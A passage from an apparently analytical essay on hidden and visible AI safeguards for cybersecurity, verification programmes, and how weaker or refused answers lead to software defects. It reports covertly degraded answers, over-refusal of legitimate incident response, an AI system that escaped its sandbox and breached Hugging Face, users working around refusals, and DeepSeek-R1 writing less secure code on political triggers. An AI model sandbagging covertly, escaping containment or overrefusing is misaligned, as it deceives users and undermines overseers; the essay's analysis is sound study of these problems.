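The LessWrong review points out that every AI company already inhibits some answers without users seeing it, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent content. Users aren't notified of unlearning or omitted training either. These measures change the model for everyone, so a published test score includes their effects. But the June safeguard depended on the request, so Fable 5 could score very well on a public coding test and then do worse on a similar task because a classifier took that task for frontier AI development.

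Still, the review concludes against secrecy, and its figures allow a rough comparison of the two designs. In its hypothetical example, a visible safeguard interferes with 0.3% of requests, ten times as many as the hidden one. The hidden safeguard then does less harm only if one secretly weakened answer harms users less than ten visible switches do. If a visible switch takes ten minutes to deal with, the weakened answer must take up less than 100 minutes. An answer that a team spots and discards in testing takes less time than that, while one that the team builds on could easily take more.

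### Anthropic's own rule for Claude

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company trains the model towards, allows Claude to decline all or part of a task without giving a reason. If Claude does help, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic considers it dishonest for Claude to give a deliberately worse answer and pass it off as the best available. Businesses that build products on Claude can limit what it does for their customers, but Claude should still tell those customers what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

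The June safeguard would have produced the kind of answer that Anthropic tells Claude not to give. In Anthropic's defence, the constitution governs Claude's behaviour, and here Anthropic, not Claude, was weakening the answers. A model altered by a steering vector may still be giving the best answer it can. Anthropic had also disclosed the practice in general terms, so it was not lying to the public.

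This defence works better for some methods than for others. If prompt modification meant a hidden instruction to be less useful, Claude would have had to break its own rule to follow it. The distinction between the company and the model makes little difference to the engineer, who gets the same answer either way and can't tell from a paragraph on page 13 of a system card which answers to distrust. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about the two designs, it preferred the visible one but still had some concerns about it.

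### How many trials it takes to notice

One bad answer proves nothing, because strong models fail sometimes. A team would have to compare success rates. Suppose its tasks succeed 80% of the time with the full model and 70% of the time with a weakened one. The number of trials it needs on each side is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

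where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size. That makes the two $z$ values 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum 7.85. Then

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.16+0.21)}{0.1^2}\approx 290.$$

A team with ten suitable tasks a week would need 58 weeks to run both sides of the comparison. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, so the model would have changed long before the team finished.

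Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the system weakens every answer on one side. If it weakens only some of them, the average falls by less, and the smaller difference takes more trials to detect. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. The table uses the two shares of weakened answers implied by Anthropic's estimates.

| Share of the team's requests affected | Average success rate | Trials needed on each side |
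|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | about 290 |
| 30% | 77% | about 2,900 |
| 3% | 79.7% | about 281,000 |

A team that suspected AI-development requests were being targeted could test only those, which would bring the number back towards 290. It could reduce the number further by giving both versions the same tasks. If only the full model solved 12% of the tasks and only the weakened model solved another 2%, about 110 tasks would be enough, with each model attempting each task once. The team could also measure something finer than success or failure, such as how fast the resulting code runs.

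All of these tests need an unweakened model for comparison, and most customers had none. The safeguard launched on the same day as Fable 5, so there was no earlier period without it to compare against. A team that found Fable 5 no better than Opus 4.8 at designing training pipelines would probably have concluded that the new model had not improved in that area.

Now suppose that 1,000 organisations did have a suitable baseline and ran the test, and that the safeguard affected one of them. About 25 of the others would see a significant fall in quality by chance. The affected organisation would have an 80% chance of seeing one. A positive result would therefore be right only about 3% of the time. This fits the LessWrong review's worry that the secrecy would make far more people suspicious than the safeguard affected. The review suggests that perhaps 10% or even 50% of organisations might start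 to wonder about every odd answer, and they would have no good way to find out whether the safeguard was responsible.

Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder for the people it targets to evade. Testing 20 disguised wordings takes 20 requests if the user is notified of each flag, but thousands if not. A large, well-funded laboratory can automate that many requests, but a small team usually can't. Secrecy might therefore have misled honest small users for longer than it misled a determined rival.

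In the event, the critics didn't detect the safeguard from bad answers at all. They read about it in the system card.

### Two accidents that users did notice

Two faults earlier in 2026 give some idea of how well users can detect a loss of quality. Nobody was trying to hide either fault, and both were easier to find than the June safeguard would have been.

The longer one involved Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three changes.

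| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but users found the tool less intelligent |
| A bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The model kept forgetting why it had made earlier choices |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause, and two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

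The instruction to keep replies short had also passed weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a broader set of tests. If that was a fall from 80% to 77%, a test like the one above would need about 2,900 trials on each side to detect it. Anthropic missed the drop in its first set of tests, even though it can run tests on that scale and could compare the tool with and without the instruction.

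Outsiders found evidence of a decline. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the individual actions by which the model reads files, edits them or runs commands. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away, and that it was reasoning less deeply. Patterns like these can reveal a change sooner than counts of successes and failures. Her findings matched the symptoms that Anthropic later explained, although the company did not confirm every claim. Such logs can show that behaviour has changed but not why, so Anthropic had to find the causes itself.

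In the same account, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to degrade the model. Anthropic probably meant the quiet cost-cutting that users suspected, but it is now hard for users to take a similar assurance at face value.

The other accident happened in February, when OpenAI's system rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex users, apparently because a bug flagged people it should not have. The subscriber behind *Ask HN* noticed within a day, and their slow answers turned out to come from GPT-5.2. They were later rerouted again even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI, and they recognised it quickly because the difference was "apparent".

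OpenAI intended its classifiers to reroute suspicious traffic, so the only mistake was which users were rerouted. At the time, notices about rerouting were incomplete. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one member appears to quote the company as saying it planned to add them throughout Codex. By April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide, users could see the rerouting in a notice, in the model name attached to each response, and in the session's log files.

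The Codex subscriber detected the switch because the replacement model had a different speed and name. The Claude Code users could compare their results with weeks of earlier sessions, and thousands of other users had the same complaint. A customer affected by the June safeguard would have had none of this evidence. Fable 5 would have appeared in the log, correctly, and few other customers would have had the same problem. The customer would have had to detect the weakening from the answers alone, as in the 290 trials.

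### What a notice repairs

If users are notified when an answer is weakened, an engineer can learn from one request what might otherwise take hundreds of trials to detect. The engineer can then check the work, switch to another tool or complain, and the developer learns about its false positives. The API's refusals are better still for an engineer who would rather have no answer than a worse one.

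Anthropic warned that the change might mean more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Its own argument for secrecy implied as much, since people can now probe the safeguard and the company may have to flag more harmless work as a result. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restriction. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while holding others back.

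A notice can't mark every loss of capability. In November, Anthropic held back some AI-research skills in Fable 5.2 itself. This involves no flag or switch, so there is no particular answer to label. A notice also can't prove that there are no hidden interventions. Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Users now know that a hidden safeguard is technically possible and that Anthropic once thought it acceptable, so they have to rely on the company's word that every intervention is visible.

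People also overlook or misread notices. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning in March, it explained the change in an in-product message, and later added startup reminders and a control for changing the setting. Most users still stayed on the lower setting, and many complained that the tool had become less intelligent. One Codex banner quoted in the developer's guide mentions possible cybersecurity risk and that responses may take longer, but not a weaker model.

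People never find out about some model switches. In some Claude interfaces, the fallback to an Opus model is automatic and the customer cannot turn it off. Each time it happens, the system emits a "session event", an entry that software can read. This fulfills a promise to make every switch visible only if somebody checks those events. An agent working overnight may switch models, finish the job and submit a patch that looks like all its others. The person who reviews the patch in the morning sees only the code, so they don't learn that the model changed.

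An error is harder to miss than a silently weakened answer. For some customers whose data it does not retain, OpenAI may return an error marked "cyber_policy" partway through an answer. This can break a program that isn't prepared for it, but it doesn't leave anyone thinking the work is complete. A team that prefers not to be interrupted can get some of the same protection if its own software monitors fallback events and records which model wrote each code change.

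## Reserving the strongest models for approved users

An engineer who sees a notice knows that a weaker model has taken over, but needs the developer's approval to get the stronger one back. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that check who a customer is and what work they do, then loosen the cybersecurity safeguards for those they approve. This works well for a security team that applies in advance, but it helps much less when a company that has never applied discovers an intruder on a Saturday night.

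### How access widened in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more organisations joined in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

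OpenAI gave more people access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone patching a program or someone planning to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added higher tiers and a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the time.

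The two programmes now look much alike. On 6 October Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and included Mythos models in all of them. Glasswing members move to the top tier. A freelance researcher with a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier and use the same models with tighter safeguards. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red. The table summarises the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

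| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | Target for a decision | Work it opens up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of an established testing team, background checks, company-controlled devices | Two weeks, currently longer | Exploit development, authorised penetration testing |
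| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Authority to test them, and tasks that Red Team Access does not cover | None; the US government takes part in each review | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments, and adults on a paid plan | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | None given | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
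| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | None given | Exploit development and penetration testing, including on models trained for security |

Applicants for the middle tier must provide a good deal of paperwork. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must document the company's security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must also name its leader and provide certifications, public research or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

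Approved users still face some limits. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier, and warns that its classifiers may block permitted work. It normally retains approved users' data to monitor for misuse.

Approval also covers only one field. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic announced a separate Life Sciences Verification Program alongside Mythos 5.1. Cybersecurity approval leaves the biology safeguards unchanged, so an engineer who secures software for a gene-sequencing laboratory could have that approval and still trigger the biology classifier.

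### What approval changes

OpenAI has measured part of the difference by testing how often models carry out advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red organisations can use, completed 95.0%.

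Blue barely changed the result because it removes only the classifiers around the model, and OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. The test is weak evidence about Blue's value for defensive work, such as reading attack logs, where the classifiers may be the main obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the Red model in a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, apparently because Red sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

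Blue users also have to wait for reduced safeguards on the newest models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher with full Blue approval therefore has to choose between the latest model with its ordinary refusals and an older one that refuses less. Both are somewhat degraded compared with the latest model without safeguards.

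### Why identity helps

A classifier has only the text to go on, and the same text can come from an attacker or a defender. Checking identity adds information that no improvement in the classifier could provide. Let $p$ be the chance that an ambiguous request comes from an attacker, $H$ the harm if the model helps that attacker, and $B$ the benefit if it helps a legitimate user. Answering does more good than harm when

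$$pH<(1-p)B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{H}{B}<\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Suppose that one such request in 100 from the general public is malicious. The developer should answer only if the harm from helping a malicious user is less than 99 times the benefit of helping a legitimate one. If vetting lowers the malicious share to one in 10,000, the limit rises to 9,999 times. These shares are invented, but they show why a developer might refuse a request from a stranger and answer the same request from an approved engineer.

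The same reasoning lets the developer restrict the public model more tightly, because the people who most need the blocked help can get it from the model reserved for approved users. That justification depends on how reliably the approval process admits them. A defender who qualifies for approval but doesn't have it faces the tighter restrictions without getting access to the stronger model.

Tiers also give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected other developers to build models like Mythos soon, possibly without adequate safeguards, and wanted the owners of important software to find its faults first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a later service that shares some of the benefit without giving users the model. The service runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of faults and suggested fixes.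 The customer never writes a prompt for Mythos, so it is hard to steer the model towards an attack. When the service launched in August, it was open only to customers on Claude's Enterprise plan.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing is the best test of whether the head start works. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, all of which it fixed. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

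Mozilla's figures suggest that engineers limited to the older model would have left many more faults in Firefox. The figures don't isolate the model's effect, because Mozilla may also have searched longer or improved its method between the two versions. But these faults were fixed, which is what matters to Firefox users.

Repairs to open-source software have fallen far behind. The May figures below come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Both cover vulnerabilities of every severity that Anthropic reported to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software.

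| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported faults that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch roughly tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 faults in just over 23 weeks, or about 23 a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more faults. The real position is somewhat better, because some of the reports were recent and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced.

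There are also plenty more faults to report. Anthropic's models had identified 37,966 candidate faults by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. In the spring, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), security writer Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and calls it a big problem that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic has since published details of many patched vulnerabilities, along with cryptographic fingerprints that let outsiders check later disclosures against its records. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the findings as invented, but it doesn't show how many of the same vulnerabilities another model would have found.

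The backlog matters to the critics' second premise, that a less reliable model leaves defects in production systems. If maintainers already have more confirmed faults than they can fix, denying them the model that is best at finding faults does little immediate harm. They need help reproducing faults, writing patches and checking that the patches work. Public models can do much of this. Anthropic reported that customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. A safeguard that interrupts repair work therefore harms maintainers more than one that only stops them from searching for new faults.

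### Who is left outside

An intruder can cross a network in hours, so a two-day wait for approval can be too long during an attack, even if it is reasonable for routine requests. The wait affects only organisations that haven't applied beforehand, but these are likely to be the ones least able to cope without help. A bank has staff to fill in such forms, while a company with four programmers may not learn that it needs approval until Claude stops in the middle of a repair.

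Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, but they need a paid plan and must provide government identification. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits to help secure their projects. A small security firm that works for clients must submit a second application, because the basic approval covers only the firm's own systems. The target turnaround for that application is about a week. Neither company's programme pages give the share of applicants it approves or the number of small firms enrolled, so outsiders can't tell how often these requirements keep people out.

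Some people cannot pass the verification checks. OpenAI excludes certain regions, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification. It also admits that its own technical error removed access from some individual Blue users, whom it asked to apply again with no guarantee of approval. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant who failed four or five times suspects a bug, and says Anthropic's process was "very clear and smooth".

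Anthropic turns away some organisations even when their identity is not in doubt. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, an earlier version of its rules from October, it considers whether a government could compel a customer to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they will also exclude some ordinary engineers because of the country they work in.

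Restricting access also affects competition among security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that a firm's success now depends partly on whether the AI companies admit it, whereas it once depended mostly on talent, data and infrastructure. A hospital whose security firm is excluded shares the disadvantage, probably without knowing it.

Even approved users can be without access when they need it. On most products, an administrator has to turn on access for the right people. If an organisation exceeds Anthropic's limit of 75 users for Red Team Access, all its teams in Anthropic's developer console lose access until it is back under the limit. An individual who loses every sign-in method for OpenAI's programme has to wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a valid recovery key. Security teams would do well to practise handling these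 problems before an intrusion.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, needed help with a real intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines. The attacker, an autonomous AI system, then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

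The responders wanted AI agents to read the log, reconstruct the attack and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include the attacker's commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the models, but TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that Claude Opus and Fable largely refused. If so, these were false positives by Anthropic's own standards, since Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign in its published categories for Fable 5.

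Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, writes that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was. It published its account on a Thursday and had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so the refusals, the switch and the analysis all happened within about four days. The delay was probably a matter of hours, and Hugging Face does not attribute any damage to it.

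On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it had been evaluating were responsible for the attack, according to an analysis of the breach by Elastic, a security software company. Cisco Talos reports that OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability, and that a model got out of its sandbox. The responders were therefore struggling with restrictions meant to stop attacks, which OpenAI had removed for the attacker.

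SANS, a security training organisation, argues that the refusals deserve more attention than the break-in. They do show that a safeguard can block legitimate users when they most need the model. Hugging Face was more restrained, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising others to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident.

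Defense Access now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, so a company in Hugging Face's position could apply for it in advance. Applying on the day of the attack would help much less, because even if Anthropic met its two-day target, approval would arrive after GLM-5.2 had finished the work.

In October OpenCode, the maker of an open-source coding agent, also reported refusals during an attack and then got access to a less restricted model.

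### A one-line repair

Far more engineers will run into the safeguards during ordinary maintenance than during a break-in. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) is an engineer's account of asking Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in a product he works on. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He looked up the verification programme and objected to the wait, the ID requirement and the loss of any exemption from data retention.

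He was partly wrong about the terms. An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, and the target for the lowest tier is now two days. His main complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic tells customers they don't need approval for everyday secure development, and fixing a small vulnerability in one's own product seems to be that kind of work.

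A senior engineer could presumably have typed the one-line repair himself, but he wanted proof that the security hole was real and that the repair had closed it. Proving that a hole is real can look like an attack. He got both proofs from GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, running on a European company's servers. He was determined enough to try another model after the refusal, so this defect didn't stay in production, but someone less interested in security might have moved on to the next task.

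### Nineteen days without the strongest models

The export controls of 12 June, which led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, were an extreme case of restricted access. The order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government gave approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for the public on 1 July. International Glasswing partners had to wait longer.

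Neither Anthropic nor the news reports of the restoration give any measure of delayed repairs, extra defects or longer outages from those 19 days. Serious damage to engineering should have left some evidence, so its absence suggests, but only weakly, that losing the strongest model was safe. Nobody seems to have tried to measure the harm, and a vulnerability that stays open for three more weeks leaves no trace unless someone exploits it.

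There are also good reasons to think the harm was small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few teams could have come to depend on it. Teams could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' products. Open-source projects had so many faults awaiting review that a pause in finding new ones might not have delayed any patches. A company searching its own code had no such backlog and may have lost more.

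Anthropic's dashboard dates each finding and records whether a patch has followed, so a researcher could compare June's discoveries and patches with those of the months before and after. If discoveries fell in June but patches did not fall later, that would support the view that maintainers' time is the real constraint.

The same suspension a year later would probably do more harm, because teams will have built their routines around these models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between the company and the administration a fragile truce. Being on an approved list does not protect users from this kind of interruption, as the Glasswing partners found.

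### The move to open-weight models

Some defenders have concluded that they need a model nobody else can restrict or withdraw. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many were running into high refusal rates on the leading models. Security companies have responded by designing products to work with several models, including open-weight ones that they host themselves. In July, fifteen of these companies formed an alliance, which has proposed a common design that keeps a customer's security data separate from the model, making the model easy to replace.

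TechTarget also describes tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and different models tended to find different ones. A team that uses two models might therefore catch more faults, even if neither ever refused.

Running a model in-house also keeps evidence private. Hugging Face's log contained credentials that the intruder had stolen, and none of them left the company's systems during the analysis. An approved user of a commercial model would usually have had to send the log to the developer and let the developer keep a copy.

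But this takes money and skill. Cisco Talos, which favours the move, warns that buying the hardware can take months and that most security teams have nobody who can run it. Hugging Face has an advantage because hosting such models is its business. Smaller firms can rent the computers, as the engineer with the one-line repair effectively did, though Cisco Talos notes that dedicated capacity is often scarce. More speculatively, it suggests that companies in the same industry pay for a shared model and govern it together. This could help small firms, but the companies might all compete for the model during an attack on the whole industry.

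An open-weight model that reads the log is better for defenders than a stronger one that refuses to, but it may be worse than a stronger model with loosened safeguards, since the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Accuracy matters in this work because a responder who misses one stolen password may leave the intruder a way back in. Hugging Face did not report how accurate GLM-5.2's reconstruction was.

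The defender also takes over supervising the model. OpenAI advises even its approved customers to run security agents in isolation, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to monitor what they do. It warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, and the Hugging Face breach showed that such a model can escape from its own developer. A small company that installs one during an emergency may skip these precautions.

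A team can test in advance whether its backup model is good enough. It can have both the backup and its usual model reconstruct an old, fully understood incident from the logs, then count what each one misses. The test would also show which of the team's ordinary requests the commercial model refuses, while there is still time to apply for approval.

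## How a weaker answer becomes a production defect

The critics' second premise is that less reliable help puts defects into production systems or leaves existing ones there. Whether this is true depends on what happens between the poor answer and the running system. A model that misses a stolen password in an old, fully understood log does the team no harm, but the same mistake in a live system can leave an intruder inside.

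For a fallback to add a defect, a classifier first has to divert a legitimate task. The weaker model then has to fail where the stronger one would have succeeded, and its mistake has to get past review and testing. Even then, the fault may sit in code that rarely runs and never hurt anyone. Up to the point of release, the expected number of extra escaped defects is

$$D=N\,d\,\Delta\,e,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $d$ is the share diverted, $\Delta$ is the extra share of diverted tasks that fail because of the switch, and $e$ is the share of those failures that nobody notices.

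Suppose engineers give a model 1,000,000 tasks and its classifiers divert 1% of them, or 10,000. The June results on Terminal-Bench suggest that the failure rate on the diverted tasks would rise by about 18 percentage points, adding about 1,800 failures. If 5% of those failures go unnoticed, about 90 more defects reach production. This figure is only a starting point because the 1% and the 5% are assumptions and the 18 points is a rough estimate.

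### Faults added and faults left in place

The formula counts only bad work that someone accepts. It leaves out existing faults that remain when a model refuses a repair or an audit. Either kind of harm can be loud (the engineer knows something went wrong) or silent.

| | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Defect added | A patch breaks the build or fails a test, and the engineer throws it away | Plausible but wrong code passes the tests and goes into use |
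| Defect left in place | The model refuses a repair or an audit, and the engineer can look elsewhere | The weaker model checks the code, misses the fault and reports that all is well |

Obvious failures, such as refusals, mostly waste time. A refusal does lasting damage only if the engineer gives up. Suppose the classifiers in the example refused all 10,000 tasks outright, one in ten tasks was a repair of a real fault, and engineers abandoned 5% of those repairs. Then 50 faults would remain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how refusals could do harm on a similar scale to bad patches.

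A missed diagnosis is harder to notice. After Anthropic added its stricter classifier in July, Mercor described Fable 5 as struggling more with diagnosis than with construction. An engineer who gets a wrong diagnosis may change something harmless and leave the real fault in place.

The harm from refusing an audit depends on what the audit would have found. In May 2026, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and the maintainers accepted one, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. Refusing that audit would have left one confirmed vulnerability in place. Mythos may have found so little because curl's maintainers had fixed more than a hundred problems identified by AI tools by February. A refusal could do much more harm elsewhere, as Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox show.

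### Code that a maintainer would reject

$\Delta$ depends on how far apart the two models are, and ordinary coding tests can miss the difference because a poor patch can pass them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the coding company Cognition that applies software maintainers' standards. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For every task they listed "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging the change into their project. A patch with any blocker scores zero, and the others get a weighted score that also covers style and readability.

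Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. Anthropic also reports plain pass rates of 30.2% and 14.5%, a gap of 15.7 points, which is close to the 18 in the example. On the 100 hardest tasks, the gap was 11.5 points. These figures compare the models on every task, but $\Delta$ concerns only the diverted ones, so the agreement is partly luck.

The Diamond results are less dramatic when expressed as failure rates. Opus 4.8 failed 85.5% of the time and Fable 5 failed 69.8%, so the older model produced about 22% more failures. A team that merged either model's patches on such tasks without careful review would mostly be merging work that a maintainer would have rejected.

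Some rejected patches contain no bug. In one task, Opus 4.8 had to write a function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings that ran over several lines, it used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The maintainer counted this as a blocker. Production users would notice nothing today, but if someone later changes where the function prints, the first line of these warnings will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error output.

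The June scores also predate a revision of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised version gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online. If one model did this more often than the other in June, the gap between their scores would be misleading.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A restriction can also make code worse when there is no second model to take over. The closest direct evidence concerns political rather than safety restrictions in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive in China.

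CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested models on 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. It added irrelevant phrases to the prompts about who or what the code was for, such as "for an industrial control system" and "based in Tibet". It paired each task with 121 combinations of phrases and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The researchers ran DeepSeek's downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the answers. A second language model then rated how vulnerable each piece of code was.

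According to Lawfare, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerabilities when the prompt had no added phrase, compared with 16% for a Western open-source model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms.

The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. In some of these cases it planned the answer in detail before refusing. Users can see a refusal, but on other sensitive prompts the model produced flawed code without warning them. In one case it wrote payment code with passwords and keys in plain view and described the code as following PayPal's best practices. The code wasn't valid PHP, so anyone who ran it would have quickly found that it was broken. The flaw in a web application for a Uyghur group was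 harder to notice because the application worked. It had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in.

Chance could explain part of the Tibet result. Each combination of phrases received 250 answers, so the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times0.81}{250}+\frac{0.272\times0.728}{250}}\approx0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. A rise of 8.2 points is a little over two standard errors, and with 120 combinations to compare with the baseline, one or two would rise that much by luck. But CrowdStrike found significant increases for several phrases, and they included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Chance would be unlikely to pick out such closely related subjects.

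The rating model is another possible source of error. Its ratings of whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Its mistakes would bias the results if it was more likely to rate code as vulnerable when the code itself mentioned a persecuted group.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training to follow the Communist Party's line might have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that association might have affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this. The model may instead do worse when a prompt mentions any contentious group, whatever the Party thinks of it. The list of phrases included "run by the Islamic State", so comparing those answers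 with the ones for Tibet would help to distinguish the two explanations.

DeepSeek's restrictions were apparently meant for political control, and nobody seems to have intended the worse code, so they are not deliberate degradation in the sense used in this debate. The study makes it more plausible that training a model to avoid attack techniques could weaken its ordinary code without anyone noticing. It gives no estimate of how often that happens in models such as Claude.

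### What reviewers miss

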